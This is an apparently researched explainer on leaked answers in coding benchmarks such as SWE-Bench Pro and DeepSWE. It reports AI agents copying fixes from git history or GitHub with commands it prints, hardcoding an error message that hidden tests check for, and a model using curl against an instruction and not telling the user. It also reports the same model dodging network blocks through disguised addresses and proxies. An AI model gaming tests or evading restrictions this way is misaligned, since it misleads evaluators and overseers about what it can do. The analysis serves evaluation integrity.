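A verifier that misgrades some models more than others can get their ranking wrong as well as their scores. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment on SWE-bench Verified suggests that this happens. Counting every solution that passed the loosened tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents, some by as much as ten places.

However, each agent gained between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, so no agent could have gained more than 5.4 points on another. If strict tests have a similar effect on SWE-Bench Pro, they can account for only part of Claude Opus 4.8's lead of nearly 11 points over GPT-5.5 in the developers' own figures, and for a smaller share of Claude Fable 5's lead of 21. Weak tests might add to the gap if one model submits more incomplete solutions than the other, but nobody has measured this for these models.

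According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE partly because it found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

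## What did Claude Opus do, and on which benchmark?

Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 passed some SWE-Bench Pro tasks by finding the project's own fix in the git history and copying it into their submissions. They could do this because the benchmark's builders had reset each repository to an old version without removing the newer ones.

### How an old repository can contain a newer fix

Git gives every commit an identifier called a hash and records which commit came before it. Branches and tags are labels that point to particular commits. A project's main branch, for example, is a label on its newest commit.

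`git clone` normally downloads every commit in a repository. A benchmark builder can then run `git reset --hard` with the hash of an old commit, which restores the old files and moves the current branch's label back to that commit. The later commits stay on the disk, and other labels, such as the tags for later releases, still point to them. CAIS found that SWE-agent, a harness used with these benchmarks, did only this reset.

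Suppose the recipe website's repository has gone back to the version in which "1h 30m" gives 30. A plain `git log` lists only that version and the ones before it, so the history seems to end there. With `--all`, the command follows every label:

```
$ git log --oneline --all --grep="hours"
7d03b5f Count hours in cooking times

$ git show 7d03b5f
-    return minutes
+    return hours * 60 + minutes
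```

The `git log` command searches the descriptions of all commits for "hours", and `git show` prints the lines that the chosen commit removed and added. The agent can then retype the change or apply it with `git cherry-pick`. Programmers use these commands in ordinary work, and they all run without internet access.

Builders can't always delete the later commits, because SWE-Bench Pro uses some of them. For example, the NodeBB task's setup takes its newer test files from the commit with the fix, so the commit must be available when the setup runs.

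### Three commands in the ansible repository

Poolside, a company that trains its own coding models, caught an agent doing this on a task from ansible, a program for configuring many computers at once. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, printed the relevant part of the log. The task concerned how ansible converts a setting to the right type, such as the text "5" to the number 5. At step 18, the agent wrote that it would search the git history for something that might serve as a reference implementation. It then ran these commands, one per step:

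```
git log --oneline --all --grep="ensure_type" | head -20
git show 9fff6d433d --stat
git show 9fff6d433d
```

The search for `ensure_type` returned a list of commits, and the agent picked the one that looked most relevant. It checked which files that commit had changed, then printed the whole change. The token count in the log rose from 53,600 at the first command to 54,500 at the last, so finding the answer took only about 900 tokens.

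This agent was apparently Poolside's own model, Laguna M.1, not Claude. Poolside was training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Over one weekend, its SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks didn't improve in the same way. This kind of training can teach a model to copy fixes if a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one.

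According to VentureBeat, the Claude Opus models ran `git log --all`, or `git show` with the hash of the fix, and pasted the result into their own change.

### Eleven or twelve rollouts per model

Datacurve's LLM judge reviewed about 90 SWE-Bench Pro rollouts from each of ten configurations and tagged as CHEATED those that passed without solving the problem. The whole-number counts below are calculated from the percentages Datacurve published for each model.

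| Configuration | Share of about 90 rollouts tagged | Tagged rollouts | Share of the model's passes | Implied passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | over 12% | 11 or 12 | about 18% | 61 to 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | over 12% | 11 or 12 | about 25% | 44 to 48 |
| Gemini models | about 1% | about 1 each | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

Twelve percent of 90 is 10.8, so each Opus model must have had at least 11 tagged rollouts if the judge reviewed all 90. The two models had about the same number, 11 or 12, but these make up a larger share of Opus 4.6's passes because it passed less often.

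The judge tagged 38 passes across all ten configurations, or about 4% of roughly 900 rollouts. In 33 of the 38, the agent had used the git history. The other five were probably stubs that passed weak tests, since that is the only other method VentureBeat describes.

The two Opus models account for 22 to 24 of the 38 tagged passes. Even if all five passes that didn't involve git history were theirs, they would have at least 17 of the 33 that did. The other eight configurations had the remaining 14 to 16 tagged passes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had none and the Gemini models had about one each, so roughly a dozen must belong to models that the press coverage didn't mention. These could be smaller Claude models or models from other companies.

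The 12% is also less precise than it looks, because each model attempted every task three times with the same prompt and repository. Four tasks could therefore have produced nearly all of a model's tagged rollouts. In that case, the comparison with GPT-5.5 would depend on four tasks where Opus copied and GPT-5.5 didn't. If both models were equally inclined to copy, a 4–0 split either way would still happen one time in eight. Both Opus versions had similar counts, which makes luck less likely, though they attempted the same 30 tasks.

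### It wasn't on DeepSWE, and it wasn't a quarter of attempts

All of these counts come from SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve published them in its announcement of DeepSWE, and people often repeat them as though Opus had cheated on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks have no merged fix to copy, regardless of what commit history its containers held.

Shi may have added to the confusion in a talk about DeepSWE by going straight from Claude's use of git history to the safeguards in version 1.1. The talk is also a likely source of another error. Shi said that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tried to recover the fix 25% and 18% of the time, which sounds like a share of all attempts. The conference's written version lists both figures as "recovery attempts", with a warning that the talk gave no exact denominators.

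Datacurve had published these same percentages as shares of passes, and they don't work as shares of attempts. A quarter of 90 rollouts is about 22 and 18% is about 16, so those two models alone would account for all 38 tagged passes, leaving none for Gemini. Shi might have been counting failed searches as well, but that would be unlikely to produce the same two percentages. The correct rate for both models is about one attempt in eight.

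### GPT models have done it too

Datacurve found no copying in its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rollouts. However, a model that copies 3% of the time could plausibly go undetected in 90 independent rollouts. If a model always copies in either all three attempts at a task or none of them, the sample can't rule out even a 9% rate.

A much larger test at Amazon's AWS AI Labs did find such cases. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran models from several companies five times on each of the 731 public tasks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 displayed the fix with `git show` at similar rates, in 5.33% and 4.67% of instances respectively.

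The two studies count slightly different things. Datacurve's judge tagged only passes, while a search for `git show` also finds agents that looked at the fix and still failed, and misses those that reached it with a different command. The harnesses also differ. Gupta and colleagues encourage models to use their tools a lot, sometimes setting Claude a target of 50 or more tool calls. A GPT model that explores more than usual is more likely to come across the later commits.

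Other evidence suggests that recent Opus models rely on leaked answers more than most models do. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with more programming languages, with and without the later commits. None of the eight scored higher without them. Opus 4.7 lost the most, 8 points or about 24 tasks. The next largest drops among the published figures were 5 points for Kimi 2.6 and 2 for Qwen 3.6-flash. Some of each drop could be ordinary variation between runs. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that in later tests at the coding company Cursor, removing access to the answers generally lowered the scores of GPT models less than those of the newest Opus models.

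Datacurve is therefore probably right that Opus, or at least Opus 4.7, uses leaked answers more often than GPT models do, though GPT models can use them too. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the AWS result is better evidence, because it covers 731 tasks instead of 30.

### Why did the agents look?

According to Datacurve, Claude tended to search the git history when the prompt didn't match the state of the repository. In the recipe website example, the prompt might ask for a change to a file named `durations.py` that the maintainer only created as part of the fix. When the agent can't find the file, it may reasonably suspect that it has the wrong version of the code, and the git history is the obvious place to check.

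Benchmarks made from old commits can easily produce such mismatches, because the prompt writer can see the finished change while the agent sees only the code from before it. If the setup has copied in newer test files, as in the NodeBB task, those files may also refer to functions that don't exist yet.

A prompt can lead an agent to search the git history even without any mismatch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that the bug was a regression, so the agent decided to look for the original fix before editing any code. It found the right commit with a single `git log` search for issue number 56. The researchers had deliberately kept the full history for this run. They consider the search a reasonable way to investigate a regression and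 blame the benchmark's design, a view that bears on whether it is fair to call the search "cheating".

The ansible log fits Datacurve's explanation less well. The agent in that log didn't mention anything missing or inconsistent and was openly looking for an implementation to follow. But it was a different model, whose training had rewarded copying, so Claude's reasons may have been different.

A mismatch also can't explain why the models behaved differently, because GPT-5.5 received the same prompts and repositories as Opus 4.7 and never copied the fix in Datacurve's sample. At most, the mismatch explains when Claude looked. Claude's thoroughness, which Shi says extends to the git logs, probably matters too. To test Datacurve's explanation, someone could rewrite the prompts to fit the old repositories and see how often Claude still searches the later commits.

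### The same leak in 2025

Claude had already done this on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In 2025, a Meta researcher reported that Claude 4 Sonnet had read future commits while working on it. SWE-bench's maintainers responded by removing the later commit history from the container images. Jain lists this change as pull request 471 and mentions further cleanup in early 2026.

The code that built the SWE-bench Multilingual images for the *Claw-SWE-Bench* runs cleaned up the commit history of Python projects but not of projects in other languages. For those, it removed only the link to the original online repository. This prevented agents from downloading new commits through the link but left those already on the disk. The task descriptions sometimes included the number of the relevant pull request, which agents could use as a search term.

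Tags can cause the same problem. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches but left tags that could lead to the solution. They also found later history in Multi-SWE-bench and in images that testers built with SWE-PolyBench's code. SWE-PolyBench's ready-made images were clean, so two groups could run that benchmark and only one would have the leak.

Someone reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, as issue 7 on the benchmark's GitHub page. In May 2026, Datacurve estimated how often different models used the leaked answers.

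### The Center for AI Safety's copy

By April 2026, CAIS had made its own repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Its researchers had found agents that looked up fixes in the git history or searched for them online, and they published a collection of the logs. CAIS offers the repaired version, with all 731 public tasks, to other testers through Harbor's registry.

When CAIS builds a container, it moves the original git history to a hidden folder and creates a new repository with a single commit named "base". An agent that runs `git log --all` then finds only that commit. After the agent finishes, the test script restores the original history so that the verifier can still use later commits if a task needs them.

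However, the original history stays inside the container. An agent that searched the whole disk might find the hidden folder, and CAIS has published its location. The researchers who tested bluemonday normally delete the old history and start again from the buggy version, which is safer but only works if grading doesn't depend on the deleted commits.

CAIS also blocks five GitHub addresses, because an agent that can't find a fix on the disk may look for it online. Poolside saw this happen after cleaning its own images. On a SWE-bench Verified task from Django, an agent tried to download the project's latest 1,000 commits from GitHub. On another, from Astropy, an agent tried to fetch an older release of the library to read one of its functions. Both commands failed, but CAIS's list would not have blocked the Astropy attempt, which used a package registry instead of GitHub.

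CAIS warns that its repairs may be incomplete and that the official SWE-Bench Pro images on Harbor may still have the leak. Anyone comparing two SWE-Bench Pro scores therefore needs to know which copy each tester used.

### What was issue 93?

VentureBeat reports that "the issue has been filed publicly" as number 93 on SWE-Bench Pro's GitHub page. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026), a blog post from the week of the launch, attributes the issue to Poolside and calls it an independent replication of Datacurve's finding. VentureBeat's readers could take its wording to mean that Datacurve filed the issue after its review.

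Poolside very probably opened issue 93, but calling its report a "replication" gets the order wrong. Adams and colleagues link to pull request 94 as Poolside's proposed fix in their post of 11 May, two weeks before Datacurve released DeepSWE. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so issue 93 came before pull request 94. The consecutive numbers suggest that Poolside reported the problem and then immediately offered a fix.

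The issue therefore supports only part of what Datacurve reported. Poolside had shown independently that SWE-Bench Pro's containers held the answers and that agents copied them. It mentioned similar behaviour in other companies' models but didn't publish rates for Claude, GPT and Gemini, so its findings can't confirm that Opus copied the answers in 12% of attempts or that GPT never did.

Adams and colleagues describe Scale AI as very responsive and thank it for helping to fix the problem, but they don't say whether it accepted pull request 94. Gupta and colleagues still describe the public containers as leaking in a version of their paper that includes results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. They may have been using images downloaded much earlier. Cursor had this problem with SWE-bench because its stored images predated the fix. A correction on GitHub doesn't change the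 copies that testers already have, so some testers could have kept running SWE-Bench Pro with the answers inside even if Scale AI had accepted Poolside's fix immediately.

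## Was it cheating, and how much did it raise Claude's scores?

Programmers often reuse each other's fixes. If a colleague had already corrected the cooking-time function on another branch of the recipe website, a programmer who found that commit should use it and mention where it came from. In an exam, the same behaviour would be cheating, because the examiner wants to know what the candidate can do without help. SWE-Bench Pro is an exam made of ordinary programming work, so people reading the same log can reasonably disagree about whether it shows cheating.

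### What the prompt forbids

In the benchmark's readme, Deng and colleagues describe the agent's task as "generating a patch that resolves the described problem". A copied fix resolves the problem, and the word "generating" alone is weak evidence that copying is forbidden. The prohibition Datacurve quotes from the prompt covers only changes to the tests. Neither sentence mentions the git history or the internet, so an agent that runs `git show` on a later commit breaks no rule stated there.

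The argument that Claude didn't cheat is that the benchmark's builders put the later commits in the workspace, gave the agent a command line, and asked for a working change.

Using the leaked answers could be cheating even if no rule forbade it. A student who finds the answer sheet on the desk during an exam knows not to copy from it. That comparison only holds if the model also knew it was being tested. The submission also counts towards a score that readers take as a measure of the model's own ability.

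Jain describes an agent in Cursor's tests that got hold of the hidden test files and hardcoded the exact error message they checked for. This is harder to defend than copying a fix, because a copied fix at least gives the user working software, while a hardcoded message may leave the bug in place.

When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a report on the model's safety and capabilities, called a system card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines reward hacking as "exploiting loopholes that go against the spirit of a task". Copying the answer to a programming test fits this definition, even if the model broke no rule and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

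### What the logs show about intent

A log contains the agent's commands, their output, the submitted change and often some of the model's written reasoning. A reader can use it to establish that an agent opened the fix and submitted the same code, but usually can't tell whether the model regarded this as illegitimate. A judge doesn't need to know the model's motive to apply Datacurve's CHEATED tag correctly.

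The agent in Poolside's ansible log wrote openly that it would look for a reference implementation, which would be odd if it were hiding something. In a similar example from Jain, the task came from a 2019 bug report about jq, a program for processing JSON. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and became more inclined to look for the solution. Jain presents this as a model noticing that it is in a test. That may be right, but a programmer who wasn't thinking about tests would also conclude that the bug had been fixed.

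Stronger evidence of dishonesty would resemble an incident that Anthropic found while monitoring its own use of Opus 5. The model had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools such as `curl`. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the rule, argued that it couldn't really apply, used `curl` anyway and didn't tell the user. When Anthropic used an experimental tool to translate the model's internal activity into text, the output included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". That tool can be wrong, but the rule, the argument and the omission are all in the record. No published log of Opus 4.6 or 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro appears to contain anything comparable.

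A log without such reasoning doesn't prove that the model wasn't cheating, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) reports that the model often reasons about being graded and doesn't always put this into words. Opus 4.8 also had this tendency. An earlier Opus model could therefore have recognised the benchmark without mentioning it.

The charge that Claude passed off copied work as its own also depends on whether it had a chance to disclose the source. SWE-Bench Pro grades only the code change, so a model that credited the original commit in its explanation would get the same score as one that didn't. Jain doesn't report how often the agents gave credit.

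"Cheating" is a fair word for the effect on the score, because a pass earned by copying the answer is almost no evidence that the model could have written the fix. But the evidence doesn't show that Claude meant to cheat.

### Cursor closes both routes

Copying an answer doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. The best way to measure the effect is to remove access to the answers and run the benchmark again, as Cursor did with several models.

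Cursor first looked at how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved answers at max effort, its highest setting. Cursor had a language model review the logs of 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts, without revealing which had passed, and classify whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The model flagged 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, 57% retrieved the fix from the web and 9% from the git history. These shares add up to slightly more than 63%, presumably because some agents used both routes or retrieved the fix and still failed.

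The web was therefore by far the more common route. In a task from Apache Druid, a database, the agent asked GitHub for the list of files changed by the pull request that contained the fix:

```
curl -s "https://api.github.com/repos/apache/druid/pulls/14092/files" | grep '"filename"'
```

This command prints only file names, although GitHub's full response also contains the changed lines. According to Jain, the agent then reproduced the fix.

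Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit until grading, and it blocked all internet access except to package registries, the sites where programmers get libraries to install. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

That is a large drop, but Opus 4.8 would have lost far more if it had needed every fix it retrieved. It passed about 637 of the 731 tasks with open access, and by the auditor's count about 401 of those passes (63%) involved a retrieved fix. Losing all 401 would have cut its score to about 32%, but it lost a net 103 tasks. If the auditor's count is right and the other passes were unaffected, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the 401 tasks without the answer.

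So Opus 4.8 mostly looked up fixes that it could have written itself. Looking them up helped the model less than it first appears, but it is just as much of a problem for the benchmark, because a tester can't tell which of the 401 passes the model would have earned without help.

### Is 14 points the right figure?

Cursor's stricter harness blocks the web and the git history, which removes ordinary, legitimate help along with the answers. An agent can't read documentation or the older commits that often explain why the code looks the way it does. Losing that help could account for some of the 14 points.

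The package registries could instead make the 14-point estimate too low. A later release of the same project will often contain the fix, and an agent may be able to download it from a registry. Poolside had caught an agent trying something similar with Astropy. Jain calls the network control "best-effort", and some answers may still have got through.

Faults in SWE-Bench Pro's tests complicate the result further. Where the tests contradict the prompt, as in OpenAI's Open Library example, an agent that follows the prompt fails, but one that copies the project's code passes. Some of the 103 lost tasks are probably like this. On these, access to the answer made up for a bad test, so failing without it doesn't mean the model couldn't do the programming.

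Cursor also has a stake in the findings because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and recommends tests such as its CursorBench, which uses private code, over benchmarks built from public projects. A study that makes public benchmarks look unreliable supports that recommendation. But Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 fell nearly 21 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest SWE-Bench Pro drop in the study, and advised readers not to rely on Composer's original score. A company trying to embarrass Anthropic would have had reason to omit that result.

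### Why did Opus 4.6 hardly lose anything?

Cursor's result for Opus 4.6 seems to contradict Datacurve's. Datacurve attributed about 25% of the model's passes to copying, but when Cursor closed both routes, the model's SWE-Bench Pro score fell by less than one point.

Datacurve counted the passes in which the agent copied, while Cursor measured how many passes were lost when the agent couldn't copy. Opus 4.6 copied in a quarter of its passes, or about 12% of its attempts. If about a quarter of those attempts would have failed without the leaked answer, as with Opus 4.8, copying would have added only about 3 points to its score.

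This calculation uses a proportion from a newer and stronger model, which is risky because a weaker model could need the answer more often. But Datacurve's 12% may be too high for the full benchmark, since a sample of 30 tasks leaves a margin of error of up to about 12 points. The same calculation gives an effect of just over one point if it uses the 4.67% rate for Opus 4.6 from the larger AWS test.

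An effect that small would be hard to detect. If 15% of the 731 tasks switch between pass and fail when the same model runs twice, the difference between the two runs' scores has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Cursor could easily have measured an effect of less than one point when the real effect was one or two, and might occasionally have done so when it was three.

The prompts and harnesses also differed. Cursor saw more attempts to retrieve answers when it told models to keep working without stopping. Datacurve's setup may have encouraged Opus 4.6 to search the history more than Cursor's did. Cursor gives an audited retrieval rate only for Opus 4.8, so there is no way to tell whether Opus 4.6 copied fixes it didn't need or hardly looked for them.

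Datacurve's judge could also have made mistakes, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference. It is easy to see in a log that an agent opened a later commit, but harder to decide whether its solution came from there, since similar code isn't proof of copying. One of SWE-bench's maintainers compared submissions to SWE-bench Verified with the gold patches, ignoring comments, and found that on average 6.7% of a submission's solutions contained the gold patch exactly, with some submissions reaching 13%. Chance matches should be rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, where the solutions are much longer.

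The most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 could have solved most of the tasks where it copied, and that Datacurve's small sample happened to contain an unusual number of them.

### The Center for AI Safety's higher score

CAIS measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6 on its repaired copy of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic reported. If a quarter of the passes behind Anthropic's figure had depended on copying, the score without them would have been about 40%. CAIS's bare harness would then have had to raise the score by nearly 17 points, which is hard to believe.

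But the comparison doesn't show that copying had no effect. CAIS used a different harness from Anthropic, and it didn't run Opus 4.6 with the history exposed. Anthropic's agent might also have had no access to the later commits, in which case its score included no copying. Cursor's result is better evidence because it compares the same model with and without access.

### Were Anthropic's published scores too high?

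Subtracting Cursor's 14 points from Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 would almost certainly be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is lower than Cursor's result with both routes closed. The pattern is similar on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model and benchmark | Cursor, open access | Cursor, routes closed | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
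| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 69.2% |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.8% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

All three of Anthropic's scores are closer to Cursor's closed results than to its open ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic's agents had less access to the answers than Cursor's, or used them less. A weaker harness with leaked answers could produce the same score as a stronger harness without them. Anthropic could settle this by stating whether its agents had internet access and the full git history, but it doesn't in the card's section on these benchmarks.

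The size of the effect therefore depends on the model and on who ran the test. For Opus 4.6, it was probably between zero and 3 points. For Opus 4.7, Datacurve's tags imply an effect on SWE-Bench Pro of about 3 points if most of the copying was unnecessary, and 12 or 13 if all of it was necessary. For Opus 4.8, it was about 14 points in Cursor's open setup and quite possibly much less in Anthropic's own setup.

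### Do other companies' models do it?

Composer 2.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell more than Opus 4.8's, so this is not only a Claude problem. In one attempt, Composer found the commit with the fix, printed it with `git show` and applied it with `git cherry-pick`.

Composer has done the same outside public benchmarks. Superconductor, a software company, tests coding agents on its own Ruby on Rails codebase. During a routine audit, one of Composer's solutions looked suspiciously close to the company's actual solution. The log showed that the agent had searched the company's pull requests, downloaded the latest main branch and cherry-picked the right commit. Other agents had also found answers in the git history, but Superconductor considered this uncommon until it tested Grok 4.5, a model from xAI.

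The GPT figures in Cursor's detailed table match the SWE-bench Multilingual results, so they don't show how far GPT models' scores would fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The table here shows each model at the highest effort level listed for it.

| Model | Open access | Routes closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
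| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Unlike Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 lost only slightly more points than GPT-5.5. The difference was between 0.5 and 1.7 points at the three effort levels that Cursor tested for both models, and 1.7 points is about five of the 300 tasks. Opus 4.6 lost less than either GPT model.

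This is quite different from Datacurve's sample, in which the GPT models never copied. GPT-5.5's score fell at all three effort levels tested when Cursor closed the routes, which a reader wouldn't expect from Datacurve's figures alone. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Cursor's agents could use the web, and a GPT model that ignores the git history might still look for a fix online.

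The drop also grew from one Opus version to the next. Jain takes this as a sign that more sophisticated models are better at finding answers. That may be true within the Opus series, but GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4, so more capable models don't always lose more. Training could matter as much as capability. It apparently did for Poolside's model, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether anything similar happened with Claude.

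Leaked answers probably raise scores more at higher effort settings. Opus 4.8 lost 8 or 9 points at its two highest settings and between 4 and 5 at the three lower ones. Companies tend to publish scores from the highest settings, where Cursor found the biggest effect.

Claude kept first place after the routes were closed. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.4 by 12 points on SWE-bench Multilingual with open access and by 7 without it. Composer 2.5 fell from slightly ahead of both GPT models to behind them.

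### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to Datacurve, so readers have to infer its position from its system cards, which treat the subject inconsistently.

Anthropic published the card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, three days after DeepSWE came out. In it, Anthropic describes SWE-Bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", where "ground truth" means the reference solutions. This is wrong for the public tasks, whose solutions are on GitHub. Anthropic may have finished the text before it saw Datacurve's report, but Poolside had described the problem more than two weeks earlier. When Anthropic corrected the card on 3 June, it changed only an unrelated detail about a token limit.

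By 24 July, when the Opus 5 card appeared, the wording had changed to "reduced public ground-truth leakage". Anthropic doesn't explain the change there. Either Datacurve's criticism or OpenAI's audit could have prompted it, since both had come out by then.

The SWE-bench sections for both models contain very little about how Anthropic guards against copied answers. The Opus 4.8 card refers readers to a memorization check in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In that check, a Claude model estimates how likely it is that the tested model remembered each submitted patch from training. It looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and allows for similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A patch copied from the git history would look much the same as a remembered one, so the check might catch some leaked answers by accident. It would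 be more likely to miss a copy the agent had reworded.

Anthropic treats retrieved answers much more strictly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In one version of the test, Claude can search the web. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions and has Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for retrieved answers. An answer confirmed to have come from such a source is marked wrong, even though the model was allowed to search. The same rule would turn the copied passes on SWE-Bench Pro into failures. The Opus 4.8 card mentions no such review for its coding scores.

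Anthropic is fairly open about reward hacking in general, but its figures don't help much with this case. For Opus 5, it used Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, and found some in which the model worked around a restriction to reach information it wasn't supposed to have, or edited tests to pass them. It doesn't give a rate for either, or mention copying from git history. At launch, Anthropic called Opus 4.7, one of the two models Datacurve accused, "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". It based this on its general assessment of the model, which covers far more than coding tests.

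During some evaluations, Opus 5 tried to get around a network block by disguising web addresses or using mirror sites and other proxies. This is more worrying than the behaviour Datacurve reported, because a blocked website is a clear sign that the agent shouldn't go there, while searching a git history that nobody has mentioned could have an innocent explanation. Anthropic says attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the activity it monitored. That activity includes all kinds of internal use, so the rate on coding benchmarks could be much higher.

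Anthropic also includes DeepSWE in the Opus 5 card, even though the benchmark doesn't favour its models. The card lists Opus 5 at 68.8% on version 1.1, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes the tasks as "written from scratch to avoid benchmark contamination".

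## What faults were found in DeepSWE itself?

Within a week of the release, Kim found that four of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions failed their own verifiers. Other users reported a broken test environment and questionable settings for one model. Datacurve fixed some of these problems in version 1.1, but later audits found that many of the tests accept incomplete work, which is a bigger problem.

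### Four reference solutions that failed

In Kim's audit, dated 31 May 2026, all 113 reference solutions failed on the first run because of a setup problem. Kim suspected the setup because 113 separate tasks were unlikely to break at once. DeepSWE's grading software starts its containers with Docker Compose, an add-on to the container program Docker, and Kim's rented Amazon machine had Docker but not the add-on. Every task therefore stopped with an error before its verifier started.

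With Compose installed, 109 reference solutions passed. The four that failed were `langchain-request-coalescing`, `narwhals-rolling-window-suite`, `prometheus-transactional-reload-status` and `skrub-duration-encoding`. Kim had been running ten tasks at a time, which can make a slow test fail, but all four failed again when run individually.

Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks had been broken from the start, their tests were unstable, or their environments had changed after Datacurve built them. The last possibility is known as dependency drift. If a task's setup installs the newest version of a library, an update can break a test that used to work.

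A broken task lowered every model's launch score only if it was broken from the start, rather than by later drift. Datacurve later reported that it had fixed dependency drift and removed unstable tests "on some tasks", but its announcement didn't name them. The launch logs could partly show which tasks broke later, because a task that any agent passed in May can't have been impossible then.

At worst, all four tasks were impossible. They make up 3.5% of the benchmark's 113 tasks, so they could lower a model's score by at most 3.5 points, and by that much only if the model would otherwise have passed all four every time. GPT-5.5's 70% is equivalent to passing about 79 tasks, which would be 72.6% of the other 109.

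Impossible tasks also affect every model, so they distort the gaps between models less than they distort the scores. GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 would be 16.6 points on the other 109 tasks. Repairing the four impossible tasks could have cut the lead to as little as 12.5 points, but only if Opus 4.7 had then solved all four and GPT-5.5 none.

Two later tests point to a similar number of faulty tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, also found four reference solutions that did not get full marks in their setup, and three other tasks whose verdict changed between repeated runs. They attributed the four failures to their own environment, not to DeepSWE, and excluded all seven tasks from their analysis. In August, Together AI, which sells access to models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Between them, the two models solved 107 of the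 113 tasks, so at most six tasks could have been impossible in the version of the benchmark that Together AI ran.

### A browser that wouldn't connect

Kim's check can miss some faults, because a task that works with its reference solution on one machine can still fail for agents on another. On launch day, a Hacker News commenter looked up the task with the worst results, `quill-shared-toolbar`. Quill is a text editor for web pages, and the task's tests need the Chromium browser. Every model had failed all four attempts. In the GPT log, the agent's own tests had passed, but the run then failed to connect to Chromium. The commenter saw the same error in an Opus log.

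Issue 13 on DeepSWE's GitHub page reports the same kind of fault, one that comes from the test environment and not from the submitted code. Infrastructure errors don't count against a model under the scoring rules that Epoch AI describes, but someone has to recognise them first. The zeros on the Quill task suggest that a broken browser connection was mistaken for an ordinary failed test.

The Quill task isn't among Kim's four, so its reference solution passed on Kim's machine. The connection may have depended on Datacurve's cloud setup or on something the agents left running in the container. One task is worth 0.9 points, so a fault like this could change the ranking only if it affected several tasks, and some models more than others.

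### The complaint about DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, passed only 8% of its attempts at launch. In issue 21, a user argued that Datacurve had treated it unfairly. The user withdrew one claim, that the model could solve three of the tasks it had failed, because the agent had been shown the tests. An agent that can read the tests can see their inputs and the required results, so its success is weak evidence that it could have passed without seeing them. Even three valid solutions would have added at most 2.7 points to the model's score.

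The user kept three other points, about cache pricing, provider routing and effort settings. The first affects only the model's reported cost. At every step, a coding agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the files and command output it has already seen. Caching lets providers store the part they have already processed and charge much less for it. *DeepSeek V4 Pro at 5% the cost of Claude* (Chen, 2026) gives the model's price as $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.003625 per million cached ones, a 120-fold difference.

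The issue's example compares a cost of $4.36 with one of $0.89. Leaving out the model's output, these figures fit a run with about 10 million input tokens, of which 8 million came from the cache:

- Everything at full price: 10.02 million × $0.435 = $4.36
- With the cache discount: 1.98 million × $0.435 + 8.04 million × $0.003625 = $0.89

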